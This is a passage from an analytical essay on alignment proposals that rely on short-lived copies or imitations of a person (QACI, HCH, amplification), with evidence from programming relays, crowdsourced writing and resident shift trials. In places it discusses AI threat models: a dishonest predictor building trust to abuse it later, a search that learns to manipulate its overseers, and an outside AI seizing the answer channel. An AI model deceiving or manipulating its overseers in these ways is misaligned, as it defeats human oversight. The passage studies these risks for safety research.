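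This is the Gandhi-Einstein loop, except that each run lasts a week instead of an hour and uses an AI's estimate of the person instead of an emulation. The researcher's circumstances are much better, though. She has a home, a telephone and friends, and she can ask colleagues for help. But her colleagues restart with her, so she has to persuade them again each time that the strange file on her computer is real.

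She may also find the situation disturbing, because if the message is there, she exists only in a calculation about what might have happened. A character in the dialogue asks whether this could drive the user mad, and another replies that some people understand the idea well enough to carry on and do the right thing. The approach therefore depends heavily on choosing such a person.

Fixing the researcher at one point in the past also fixes her values, and everything depends on them. Leake argues that a reasonable person would use her answer to ask for a world in which people can keep reflecting and changing their minds, rather than to impose the tastes of one year, such as by making everyone watch the most popular television programme of 2023. This is a good argument if the researcher is reasonable to begin with and stays so while reading several hundred weeks of her own notes.

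### What fits in a gigabyte

In discussions of QACI, people usually assume the block is one gigabyte. When a critic doubted that someone whose memory keeps disappearing could solve a hard problem, a defender replied that a gigabyte holds a lot of text. A gigabyte can store about a billion characters, or roughly 167 million English words.

The user can read only a small part of that. Reading 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day, she would need almost two years to finish the whole block. In one week she could read about 1.7 million words, roughly 1 percent of it, and would have no time left to add anything. So the size of the block matters far less than how well earlier runs have organised it.

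The scheme gives her one tool that the Gandhi-Einstein lacks. Because her answer can be any mathematical expression, she can include a calculation and have its result appear in the next run's message. She might ask for the shortest proof of a theorem, and her successor could read it even if finding it would take longer than the age of the universe. The idealised mathematics ignores computing time. A real AI system would have to guess the result or find a shortcut, as it would for everything else in the chain, so the benefit depends on how well it guesses.

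Calculation can replace much searching and checking, but it is less clear that it can replace experience. If the user needs to live with a moral question for several years before she understands it, her notes can record that someone reached a conclusion, but she will not have spent those years on it in any of her runs.

### A million weeks without an accident

In a series of runs, one bad week can spoil every run after it. The user might be hit by a truck and leave no answer, spill coffee on the keyboard and submit nonsense, or have an unusually bad idea and present it well.

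Suppose each run has a one-in-a-million chance of such a failure. The chance of completing a million runs without one is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of no failures in a million runs, the user would need a failure rate of about one in 20 million.

People aren't that reliable. An adult with a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in a given year has about a one-in-52,000 chance of dying in a given week. A million such weeks would include about nineteen deaths, plus illnesses, family emergencies and power cuts.

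These numbers treat each week as independent, which isn't quite right. The user is repeating a week that she survived in real life. The truck takes the same route every time unless her actions change it, so she is in danger mainly because the message changes what she does. She may leave the house at a different time, or stop sleeping because she read in a file on her computer that the world's future depends on her. Some of these changes will recur in every run.

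The system can easily solve part of the problem by ignoring any answer that isn't a valid mathematical expression of the right kind and moving on to the next most likely answer from that run. This handles most accidents like coffee spills, but it doesn't catch a valid expression with the wrong content. That is a serious gap in the basic chain, because any run can declare its answer final, so a run that has gone wrong can end the chain without having to persuade any later run.

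Leake proposes redundancy to deal with missing and incoherent answers. The user can set up a large network of runs instead of a single line. Many runs work side by side, and each later run reads the answers of several earlier ones, so if one run returns nothing, later runs can use the others' answers. In discussion, she has suggested asking a thousand versions of the user a thousand slightly different forms of the question, then filtering out the garbled replies.

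This works extremely well against independent accidents. Suppose a single run fails 1 percent of the time, ten thousand times as often as before. If every step uses five independent versions, all five fail together only once in ten billion steps, and a chain of a million steps has about a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking.

Now suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects every version. The chance that all of them fail together is then one in 10,000 at each step, or about a hundred such failures in a million steps. Using a thousand versions instead of five would not change that number. A blind spot about her own motives or a theorem she misunderstood at university would be present in every version, just as a flaw in a snapshot would be. Varying the wording of the question helps only if the failure depends on the wording.

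The restarts also share the world around her. If another group is close to launching a dangerous AI that week, the launch may happen in many versions of the week, and the AI could take control of the channel through which she answers. Leake lists protection against this as unfinished work. A short interval reduces the risk, as does choosing a week when nobody is close to building such a system.

If every run had to find the random block again, the small chance of locating the wrong week would add up, just as the chance of meeting a truck does. Leake therefore has later runs reuse the location that the first search found for the question, though the system must still find each new answer.

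The user would also need more than 33 hours, a large part of the week, to read a thousand answers of 500 words each. An automatic filter could discard obvious nonsense, but if it has to choose the wiser of two sensible answers, the outcome depends on its judgement as well as the researcher's.

### Ideas that spread through the network

The dialogue also raises the possibility of "weird memetic selection effects", meaning that some ideas might spread through the runs because they are good at getting passed on, whether or not they are true. The character who asks about this also mentions the truck, and the reply about redundancy addresses only the truck. In a separate discussion, Leake had no answer to the problem but thought it unlikely enough that the plan still had promise.

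It is easy to see how such an idea might begin. One run writes that a certain danger is so important that every future run must read about it first. The next run, being conscientious, moves the warning to the top of the notes and adds an example. A dull but correct finding has no such instruction attached and is more likely to disappear when the notes need shortening. None of these runs has to drift very far, because the change builds up in the text. (Experiments on chains of people show how much a message can change when each person passes on only what they took from it.)

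Redundancy protects the project against missing answers, but it can make this worse by giving a persuasive error more ways to spread. Suppose there are 1,000 runs in each layer, and each run reads the notes of three runs from the layer before and adopts a striking idea if it finds it in any of them. An idea that starts in a single run will reach about three runs in the next layer and nine in the one after that. After seven or eight layers, it will typically have reached most of the thousand.

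The user could adopt an idea only if it appears in at least two of the three sets of notes. An idea found in only one run would then almost always disappear in the next layer. That helps if the idea is a delusion, but a discovery also begins in one run and would disappear just as quickly. She can make an exception for proofs, because each run can check a proof independently. Arguments about what people ought to value are much harder to check, and the chain exists largely to settle such arguments.

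## Many copies that each work for a day

Copies of one researcher can work side by side instead of one after another. Then no run has to wait for the one before it, and no single set of notes grows until nobody has time to read it. HCH, the tree of copies that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016, works this way.

### A tree of Hughs

Christiano's definition begins with a person called Hugh, who has a machine that answers questions by perfectly imitating what Hugh would reply if he had the same machine. The imitated Hugh can therefore consult another imitated Hugh, who can consult another, without end. Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

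Nobody could run this ideal, because it never ends and every imitation in it is perfect. A version that someone could build replaces the perfect machine with a prediction program, P:

HCHᴾ(question) = P's prediction of Hugh's answer, if Hugh can consult HCHᴾ

P has to predict Hugh afresh at every point in the tree, so a mistake can enter anywhere and travel upwards.

A practical tree must also have a finite depth. Suppose each copy works for one day and can ask ten others questions, and the tree goes five levels below the top. It then contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 copies, which together do about 304 years of work. No copy is ever more than a day older than the snapshot. If copies can pause while they wait for answers, and there is enough hardware, the whole job takes six subjective days, one for each level.

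This works well for some problems. Someone choosing a place to live might consider 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and check 20 things about every neighbourhood, such as safety and price. That makes 120,000 checks, which is too many for one person. In a tree, each check can go to a different copy, other copies can sum up each neighbourhood, and the copies above them can compare the results. Very little gets lost, because house prices in one city have almost nothing to do with the crime rate in another.

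Most problems are more tangled than that, and the copies near the top learn about them only through summaries. If every copy writes a 3,000-word answer, a copy that consults ten others reads 30,000 words, which takes two hours at 250 words a minute. The 100,000 copies at the bottom write 300 million words in total, but the copy at the top reads only 30,000. At each level, a copy has to drop nine tenths of what it read without knowing which details will matter to the copies above it.

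Nobody would have to run all 111,111 copies. Christiano's plan for approximating HCH, called iterated distillation and amplification, alternates between two steps. In amplification, Hugh answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model. In distillation, developers train a new model to give the same answers without the help. If the first model imitates one day of Hugh's work and he consults ten copies each time, the second model imitates 11 days of work and the third imitates 111. After five rounds, the model imitates the whole tree, even though Hugh never consulted more than ten copies for any answer.

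Drift can return over these rounds, even though no copy runs for more than a day. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* compares the process to a random walk through the space of possible minds, in which developers judge each step by imperfect local standards and have no reason to expect to end somewhere good. If each round had a 98 percent chance of preserving some disposition of Hugh's, the chance that it survived would be about 90 percent after five rounds and about 55 percent after thirty. Hugh takes part in every round, which gives the developers a fixed point of comparison. But he sees only the model's answers, so he may miss any change that doesn't show up in them.

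### Why a day

The stated reason for making the copies short-lived is a shortage of training data, not the risk that their values might drift. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this reason in a 2018 critique, which MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, published together with Christiano's replies. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, developers would train the imitations on examples of people at work, and they couldn't collect enough examples if each one took a month.

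A forty-year career could supply about 10,000 examples of what a person does in a working day, about 480 of what they do in a month, 40 of what they do in a year, and none of what they do over a period longer than a career.

Checking the imitations takes data too. One scheme that Yudkowsky discussed would train a million different predictors and discard those that a real person's behaviour proved wrong. A dishonest predictor could give a harmful message a one-in-a-million chance and lower the probability of everything else the person might write by only a millionth, so each comparison with the real person would be very weak evidence against it. Yudkowsky estimated that the developers would need about 14 million comparisons. That is roughly 38,000 years of human work if each comparison takes a day, and over a million years if each takes a month. Christiano replied that, with some clever mathematics,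 the number of samples per bad predictor could probably stay small, though he had become pessimistic about the scheme for other reasons.

Protection from drift is therefore a by-product. Someone might find a way to learn a person's behaviour over a whole year from very little data, which would remove the stated reason for short episodes without reducing the risk of drift. The data problem also doesn't arise for an emulation, which copies the brain instead of learning from examples. The case for restarting an emulated Hugh every day therefore has to rest on drift (or fatigue, as Hanson argues), but nobody chose the figure of one day with drift in mind.

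### Learning algebra by the evening

Yudkowsky doubted that day-long copies could do advanced work. He asked Christiano to imagine a copy who starts the morning knowing only arithmetic and is clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He then asked how any number of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimization.

Hessian-free optimization trains a neural network using the curvature of its error (how fast the slope changes) without writing out the Hessian, the full table of curvatures. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table would have a trillion entries. Yudkowsky picked this example because he could think of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for someone to build with it. A second derivative on its own is easier to explain because people can picture it as acceleration.

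A copy who reaches algebra at the end of the day never gets to calculus, and the next one starts again from arithmetic. Yudkowsky accepted that the copies could produce the invention by carrying out the steps of some other program that was itself intelligent. They would then be like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. He also understood that the imitations might be less capable than an average person, and he wasn't sure that a system of such people, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel.

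Yudkowsky's deeper worry was about values. When he asked what a large tree would look like in practice, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass on the phone numbers of other people, while nobody has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and people outside the room receive sensible replies. Searle concluded that such a system understands nothing. Yudkowsky assumed that the system could understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, and pointed out that if the room orders dinner in Chinese, the man's own taste in food has no influence on the order.

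The same would apply to good people who operate a machine they don't understand. Giving them permission to break the rules wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell when to break them. A copy who doesn't understand Hessian-free optimization can't tell whether the others are using it for something harmful.

Longer lives would ease the problem. Yudkowsky wrote that a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do nice things, although it might still go wrong in the ways civilizations do. Its members could learn calculus and come to understand what they were building, so their values would have some influence on it. If he is right, a one-day limit seriously harms safety as well as skill, because it keeps each copy's values close to Hugh's but also stops those values from affecting the result.

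### Christiano's replies

Christiano agreed that a system made of well-meaning parts can have bad aims, but he argued that these aims come from particular processes inside the system that search for whatever achieves some goal. He calls such a search "optimization". He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. On this view, Hugh's copies need to avoid setting up a process that works against Hugh, but they don't each need to understand the whole system.

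One commenter found this naive, because even ordinary employees have aims that differ from their employer's. Christiano answered that his goal was to remove the pressure towards bad aims, and that he had never claimed to have achieved it. He was still struggling with several sources of that pressure. The copies might deliberately run powerful searches to stay competitive, and lose control of them. Ideas might spread through the tree because they are good at spreading, as they might in Leake's network of repeated weeks. Or a copy might occasionally turn against the project, by chance or because of an unusual situation.

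Yudkowsky described a version of the first danger, in which the tree ends up searching for whatever wins its members' approval. If the search is much more capable than they are, he would expect it to find ways to manipulate them, since people who have had one day to think are easy to fool. Christiano agreed that this would put them "back to square one", but replied that many copies can examine a proposal produced by a much smaller search, and that the task of judging it may also divide into simple parts.

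He also agreed that the method can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expects people to eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person gets only a short time. They could fail to do so if reading notes takes up each person's whole hour, as in the toy model, although each person has less to read when the work is divided well across the tree.

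The two also disagreed less than it first seems about how exact the imitations need to be. Yudkowsky was enthusiastic about perfect imitation, because a perfect copy of a good person would be as good as the person, but he thought it was harder to achieve than superhuman ability. For example, it is harder to build a program that plays Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that no scholar can tell them apart than to build one that beats him. An imitation that was exactly like Christiano but five IQ points duller would be fairly safe. One that only passed for human could differ from a human in any way that a human judge can't detect, and a one-day test would cover only differences that show within a day. Christiano also thought perfect imitation was implausible, and planned to have stronger overseers look inside weaker models for harmful intentions.

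### A week each, or ten minutes

The exchange drew a long discussion on LessWrong titled *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. One commenter doubted that short-lived copies could do a year's worth of first-rate scientific work. Christiano asked whether he really believed that 100,000 scientists who each think for a week, one after another, couldn't match one scientist who thinks for a year. Those weeks add up to more than 1,900 years.

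The commenter replied that a week might well be long enough. He guessed that a scientist could absorb the results so far in a day or two and spend the remaining days adding to them. But he didn't believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though they would have 190 years of thinking time in total. None of them could hold the problem in their head. They would become "human transistors", each doing a small mechanical step in a larger mind that nobody had checked for safety.

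So a short episode may do worse than waste time on orientation. This commenter thought there was a threshold, somewhere between ten minutes and a week, below which no amount of extra labour helps. Another commenter thought the threshold could be higher for the most creative problems, because a scientist might need the entire week to digest what earlier ones had done and then vanish, and the next would have to spend a week digesting it again.

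Christiano responded that no single copy has to absorb everything, because the copies can divide the knowledge as well as the work. Suppose a theory holds that reality is the only thing that meets two conditions, A and B. One copy can answer questions about A and another can answer questions about B. He thinks anything that people can write in formal notation, such as calculus, can be divided this way. Intuition then mainly helps people reach faster the conclusions that the formal rules would also produce, and a very large tree of copies doesn't need that speed.

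This is plausible for using calculus but less so for inventing it, since someone has to notice that the notation is worth having. Christiano thought people could learn to divide even a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces, without acting as transistors, and he expected good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later a reader asked whether any had appeared and suggested that they hadn't. Christiano answered that there was reasonable progress on questions of the same kind that he considered easier. The exchange left the central disagreement open. Christiano had proposed settling it by experiment, while Yudkowsky rested his case on argument. (People have since tried passing unfinished programming problems along a line of strangers, and software agents now split large projects between them, though neither case involves copies of one person.)

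### Ramanujan's hunches

Some skills may be impossible to write down in any notation. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who died in 1920, is famous for results that seemed to come to him in a flash. Mathematicians have since proved most of them, so explicit reasoning can evidently check his work. A critic of HCH asked whether explicit reasoning could also have produced the results, given that no mathematician since has reasoned in his style.

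HCH has to meet a high standard here because Christiano wants it to supervise powerful AI systems. To do that, it should know everything relevant that the supervised system knows, or the system could use its extra knowledge against it. For example, if an AI proved theorems as Ramanujan did, and HCH could only check the proofs, the AI would know things that HCH didn't.

One answer is that the flashes are partly legend. In the best-known story, the mathematician G. H. Hardy said his taxi had a dull number, 1729, and Ramanujan replied that it is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways. Bruce Berndt, who went through all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, says Ramanujan had recorded this fact before he came to Cambridge. Berndt believes Ramanujan worked out every result step by step.

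Another story concerns a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan said that he knew the answer was a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) the minute he heard the problem. The steps are short. The condition works out to

x² = n(n + 1)/2

and multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives

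(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians solve with continued fractions. One solution is house 204 on a street of 288. An expert could see the connection within a minute, and a copy of Hugh could follow it in an afternoon if someone told him where to look. Ramanujan needed years of practice to know where to look, and a copy that restarts every morning can't build up that practice.

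Christiano has argued that the tree can use a hunch without understanding it. Suppose a mathematician's hunches are correct in 950 of 1,000 cases that the copies can check. The copies can then reasonably rely on the next hunch, just as people rely on a colleague with a good record. This doesn't hold for a source that is accurate in order to win trust and abuse it later. Its record would look just as good, so the copies would need to know why its hunches are right, which they can't learn from the record.

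Finding out why could take a lot of work. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these discussions, pointed out that understanding how a program works may take far more effort than running it. Christiano assumed that it takes only some fixed multiple of the effort of running it. If the multiple were 10, a program that takes 1,000 copy-days to run would take 10,000 to understand. If the effort instead grew with the square of the running time, it would take a million, nine times what the whole five-level tree provides. The copies could safely refuse to trust anything they can't understand in the copy-days available, but they would then probably have to reject Ramanujan.

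Dai also raised the case of a skill that exists only in the connections of someone's brain and that the person can use only when they see the kind of material they trained on. If each copy receives just a few sentences, no copy sees enough to use the skill. Christiano accepted this. The tree would have to relearn the skill from scratch, in a form that it can divide, and he thought the real test was whether it could eventually do that for any skill.

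### Coordination among people who agree

Even if all knowledge can be put into words, it still has to reach the copies that need it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth bases his doubts about HCH on ordinary organisations. He has worked at start-ups of about twenty people who shared a goal and weren't trying to take credit from each other, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

Dai wasn't convinced that this carries over. In most economic models of why organisations waste effort, the waste comes from people wanting different things and largely disappears when they all want the same thing, as copies of Hugh presumably do. Gathering information is also expensive for a company, but a tree has almost unlimited free labour. Dai is also sceptical of HCH, but he thought Wentworth still had to explain why shared goals and free labour wouldn't be enough.

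Part of the explanation is that people who agree still don't know each other's circumstances. During the pandemic, the members of one shared house spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. The negotiations mostly ended when the house started charging one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection that somebody brought home. The members trusted each other to report honestly, but only the person who wanted to see a friend knew what the visit was worth, which is why the price helped. Similarly, a copy that checks one module of a bank's software doesn't know which of its findings would solve a puzzle in another branch of the tree.

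Wentworth added that people hide evidence against their own conclusions by reflex. Hugh's copies would do the same, and an answer that leaves out such evidence looks stronger, so the copies above are more likely to pass it on. This point is persuasive because the problem arises without any change in anyone's values, and resets don't prevent it.

Someone suggested having the tree spend 90 or 99 percent of its effort on checking and organising itself. A company couldn't afford that, but even at 99 percent the five-level tree would have about three of its 304 years left for direct work. Wentworth replied that the tree would have to invent the checks and incentives itself, which looked about as hard as the alignment problem it was supposed to solve. That may be too pessimistic for routine work, where many of the checks already exist, but people want HCH for work that isn't routine.

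### Whether an imitation can go on learning

In Christiano's plan, the supply of data limits each copy to a day of work. In a 2025 debate with Cole Wyeth, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a learned imitation may have a similar time limit however much data there is. He accepts that imitation learning can capture what a person knows at one moment, but doubts that it can capture how they become an expert over the following months.

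His example was AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Suppose developers stop its training at a rating of about 2500, the level of a human grandmaster. They then train a second program, a general-purpose neural network, on records of every stage of AlphaZero's improvement. Could the second program, with its internal settings frozen, continue the improvement by itself up to a rating of 3500? Byrnes was sure it couldn't, and Wyeth agreed. Byrnes then asked why anyone should expect an imitation of a scientist to carry on a scientist's progress.

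Wyeth answered that future imitations won't be frozen, because humans learn and a good enough imitation of a human will learn the way humans do. Byrnes replied that something has to change the system's settings as it learns. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he argues that the learning would then come from the code that makes those changes, and that this code isn't doing imitation learning.

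That matters for safety because the reason to trust an imitation is that it has learned only to imitate. Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning from its score, it will soon stop being kind. Wyeth wants to avoid this by choosing, from a large family of learning methods, the one whose behaviour best matches a particular person. The imitation would then learn the way that person does, with no score to corrupt it. Byrnes accepts that this could work in principle if such a family were available, but nobody has one.

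If Byrnes is right, a learned imitation barely develops during a run, so it would gain little more expertise by running for longer than a day. All the growth has to happen in the notes and in the structure of the tree, and Yudkowsky's objection applies fully. If Wyeth is right, an imitation could work for years and become an expert, but it could also drift as people do. The same is true of an emulation, because it copies the brain's means of learning.

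Byrnes also asked why Wyeth needed an elaborate plan if such an imitation existed, rather than running a million copies at 100 times human speed to work on AI safety. Wyeth answered that it may be hard to imitate someone faithfully for a thousand years, with no human example to compare against. He thought running copies for shorter periods on many problems at once would be powerful, but probably much less capable than easier and less safe methods.

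### Where the values would settle

Short-lived copies keep Hugh's values roughly where they were at the snapshot. HCH was also supposed to deliver the judgement he would reach after long reflection, which assumes that such reflection would lead him to a particular conclusion.

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth isn't sure that it does. He believes that a person's values are about as complicated as their mind, so the only way to find out what those values imply is to run the mind. He suspects that the result depends on the mind's surroundings and may not be unique. Two emulations of Hugh, one in a village and one in a research laboratory, could both reflect for a century and end up wanting different things. A tree of one-day copies would add a third set of surroundings, in which Hugh only ever experiences a day of work.

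Dai objected that nobody knows whether there are correct answers about how to turn a person's conflicting feelings into consistent goals. If there are, an emulation might never find them because it lacks the philosophical skill or interest. He fears that people who control the resources of whole stars might use them for something terrible, or waste most of them on a mistake. He would prefer a pause in AI development until philosophers understand how to make progress on such questions.

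Wyeth replied that his plan is meant to prevent extinction and doesn't need every emulation to find the right values. He would accept losing 10 or 20 percent of what the future could hold, and would choose the first people to copy partly for their skill at philosophy. Dai saw a political problem with choosing people this way. Philosophical skill tends to go with atheism, for example, so the first group would be unrepresentative and many people would oppose it.

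Wyeth also mentioned a use for emulations that hardly raises these questions. An emulation could run alongside the living person for only twenty seconds at a time and predict whether they will soon regret the reasoning step they just took. The person would do all the long-term thinking, and the emulation would only give early warnings.

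## What handovers cost people: a programming relay and hospital shifts

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether many short-lived workers can solve a problem that none of them has time to understand. People can try a version of this by passing unfinished work to somebody who has never seen it, and who is then in much the same position as a fresh instance.

### Ten minutes per programmer

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran a relay of this kind from September to November 2018 to test whether people can solve hard problems by dividing them into self-contained parts, as HCH requires. The 103 volunteers were programmers, and the problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that take insight and working code to solve. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

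The first player received only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A second player then took over both, and so on. The relay ended when somebody computed the correct answer, which the website can check automatically.

The relay players put in 48 hours of work and solved four of the 40 problems they started. One player working alone would have needed roughly 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and even at 90 minutes each would have solved 32 in the same time.

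That comparison is too harsh on the relay, because the players had little time for each problem. Forty-eight hours is 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per problem. Only 25 of the 40 problems had a chain of more than five people, so the other 15 got at most 50 minutes of work each. A programmer working alone might not have finished some of those in 50 minutes either.

The longest chain had 41 players. Their problem, Pandigital Step Numbers, was to count the numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. The players made substantial progress, but one line of their code was wrong. The program tracked which digits a number had used so far, and that line marked the number's first digit as unused. The bug was still there when the last player finished, after almost seven hours of work.

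If each player had an independent 10 percent chance of finding such a bug, thirty players would have only about a 4 percent chance of all missing it. So either each player's chance was much lower than 10 percent, or their failures weren't independent. Both are plausible, because ten minutes is a short time to understand a large program, and anyone who trusts the existing code will look for the trouble somewhere else.

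Another chain came even closer. After thirteen attempts at a problem called A Scoop of Blancmange, the players' answer was off by one part in a hundred million, which the website counts as a failure. Someone who had written the whole program would probably have had a good idea of where such a small error came from.

One participant later said that on some problems he could follow the work so far and carry on, but on others he opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried and gave no clear next step. A few times he needed all ten minutes to read the problem and the notes, so he handed them on without adding anything. This is the reading limit from the toy model of the one-hour loop, and the relay reached it with only ten pages of notes.

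### What made a turn useful

The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific task. For example, one problem needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime. He could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

This worked because the task had a clear boundary, with a number going in and a yes or no coming out. The project's leader drew the same lesson from watching the games, and now starts dividing a problem by deciding what each part should return. Finding a bug often lacks such a boundary because the player has to understand both the mathematics and the code, which may be why the faulty line in the 41-player chain lasted so long.

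Players also invented ways to make the notes quicker to read. They put labels in square brackets and crossed out dead ends, so their successors could see which parts to skip. On one problem, several players spent their turns tidying the document and writing clear next steps.

Tidying the notes can easily be worth a whole ten-minute turn. Suppose messy notes take eight minutes to read and tidy notes take three. A player who inherits messy notes has only two minutes left to work on the problem, so even if tidying takes three whole turns, the group loses six minutes of work, and every later player gains five. A reader of the results suggested periodically assigning a player to do nothing but organise the notes, and at least one group had already written that strategy into its document.

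For a series of resets, this means that some episodes should probably be devoted entirely to the handover notes. The operators would have to plan for this, because a new instance will usually start working on the problem and realise that the notes are the obstacle only when much of its episode is over.

### How much weight the relay can bear

Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on problems like these. It said "probably" because it hadn't rigorously compared the relay with people working alone. Practised teams might have developed much better strategies. The project's leader later said he couldn't tell whether the trouble came from the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software.

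Ten minutes is also an extreme limit. The programmer who invented the game guessed that ten-second turns would make it impossible and two-week turns would make it quite a bit easier. He also expected the effect of the handovers to depend on the work. He thought building the visible part of an application, where the next step is usually obvious, would take less than twice as long in ten-minute turns. But he doubted that any number of copies of himself could translate a complicated sentence into good French in ten-minute turns without translation software.

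In 2019 Ought moved on to trees of sub-tasks, using software called Mosaic. Each user sees only one sub-task, so there is no ten-page document to read. Someone still has to write a sub-task that makes sense by itself, which takes some understanding of the larger problem. Unlike a Mosaic user, a relay player who received a badly chosen task could look at everything else and choose a better one.

### Articles written in small pieces

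People have had more success dividing up work when the product is an article. *Big Thinking in Small Pieces*, a 2016 report by Spice for Carnegie Mellon University, describes the Knowledge Accelerator, a system in which non-experts, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, answered questions such as how to unclog a bathroom drain. Each worker gathered or arranged a small part of the material. A machine-learning program grouped what they found, built an outline from it, and assigned new tasks accordingly.

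The researchers tested the system on 11 questions. Paid reviewers rated its articles significantly higher than comparison web pages, which included the top five Google results and some pages by well-known experts. Campus Technology's *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (2016) reports two exceptions, both about travel, where commercial websites already put a lot of effort into good guides.

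So a crowd can produce a coherent text even when no member sees all of it. But the reviewers also came from Mechanical Turk, and readers who prefer one article to another may not notice if its advice is wrong. Each article cost about $100. Aniket Kittur, one of the researchers, said a simpler format, such as a list, might have been much cheaper, so a good part of the money apparently went on making the pieces fit together.

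Tests of CrowdForge, an earlier system from the same university, compared groups more directly with people working alone. Groups wrote short articles in pieces, while eight individuals each wrote a whole article on the same subjects for $3.05. Fifteen people rated the groups' articles above the individuals' and about level with a Wikipedia entry. The groups' articles also varied less in quality. Kittur was pleased but said that none of the articles would win any awards.

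This went much better than the relay because an article on blocked drains is easy to divide into parts and can survive a mistake. Advice about plungers hardly depends on advice about chemicals, and a weak paragraph makes the article only slightly worse. In a program, one wrong line can make the answer useless.

The Knowledge Accelerator also had software that stayed in place from one worker to the next and did much of the work of keeping track of the big picture. *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016), the paper that introduced the system, explains that earlier projects relied on a few people for this, and that these people became a bottleneck. Operators of human imitations could use software in the same way, and a program that only sorts notes has no values of its own to drift. The arrangement gets riskier as the program takes over more of the judgement, because the imitations are there to supply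 that judgement.

### Hospital shifts

Hospitals face a similar choice about how long shifts should be, and mistakes there are more serious than in a puzzle. American residents, who are doctors in training, have long worked shifts of 24 hours or more. Shorter shifts let them sleep, but a patient who stays for several days is then handed over more often. A limit on shift length therefore resembles a cap on an instance's working time, except that it guards against tiredness instead of drift.

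One large trial, iCOMPARE, found little difference in patient safety between standard and more flexible limits on residents' hours (Silber, Bellini and colleagues, 2019, *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules*). It randomly assigned 63 internal medicine training programs to one of the two sets of rules for the 2015–2016 academic year. One group kept the national standard of the time, which limited first-year residents to 16 hours in a row. The other could schedule longer shifts within a limit of 80 hours a week.

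The trial tested whether longer shifts were worse by more than a fixed margin, which for deaths within 30 days was one percentage point. Longer shifts did not raise deaths by more than that. In the programs with longer shifts, 12.5 percent of patients died within 30 days during the trial year, compared with 12.6 percent the year before, according to Physician's Weekly (2019). The trial couldn't rule out harm beyond the margins set for readmissions within 30 days and prolonged hospital stays.

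Two sleep researchers, Landrigan and Czeisler (2019), objected in *Patient Safety under Flexible and Standard Duty-Hour Rules* that the margin was unreasonable because it would have allowed mortality to rise from 12.5 to almost 13.5 percent. A simple calculation supports them. If a quarter of those deaths came from medical errors, fatal errors would have to increase by about a third to add one percentage point. Mortality is an insensitive measure of harm from handovers, because most patients who die would have died anyway and most mistakes aren't fatal.

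Counting the mistakes themselves is more sensitive, and Landrigan and Czeisler had reason to expect fewer of them on short shifts. In an earlier randomised trial by their group, residents made 36 percent more serious errors on a schedule with frequent shifts of 24 hours or more than on one that limited shifts to 16 hours. The group's later and larger trial, ROSTERS, found the opposite.

### More sleep and more errors

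The ROSTERS trial compared two schedules for resident physicians in six American intensive care units for children between 2013 and 2017 (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*). One schedule included shifts of 24 hours or more. The other moved residents between day and night shifts of no more than 16 hours. Each unit used both schedules in random order, so the researchers could compare its results under the two. A unit had four months to get used to each schedule, and the researchers then collected data for eight months.

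To find errors, physicians followed the residents around the clock, for 72,102 hours, while nurses searched the patients' charts. Two other physicians, who didn't know which schedule a case came from, then classified every suspected incident. An error counted as serious if it harmed a patient or could easily have done so.

| | Shifts of 24 hours or more | Shifts of 16 hours or less |
|---|---|---|
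| Residents' working hours per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Residents' sleep per week (hours) | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| 24-hour periods with under 4 hours of sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Residents' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| Serious errors by all staff per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |

The residents slept more on the short shifts but made more serious errors. The risk of a serious error was 53 percent higher on those shifts, after adjustment for differences between units and periods. Results varied widely between units. With short shifts, the risk rose in three units, almost sixfold in one of them. Two units showed no difference, and in one the risk fell by about three quarters.

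Landrigan and colleagues name badly managed handovers as one possible reason why trials of shift length disagree. But the short schedule also left each resident with about 31 percent more patients, because the hospitals covered the same wards with fewer residents present at a time. The three units with the heaviest workloads at the start got worse under the short schedule, and the unit with the lightest workload got better.

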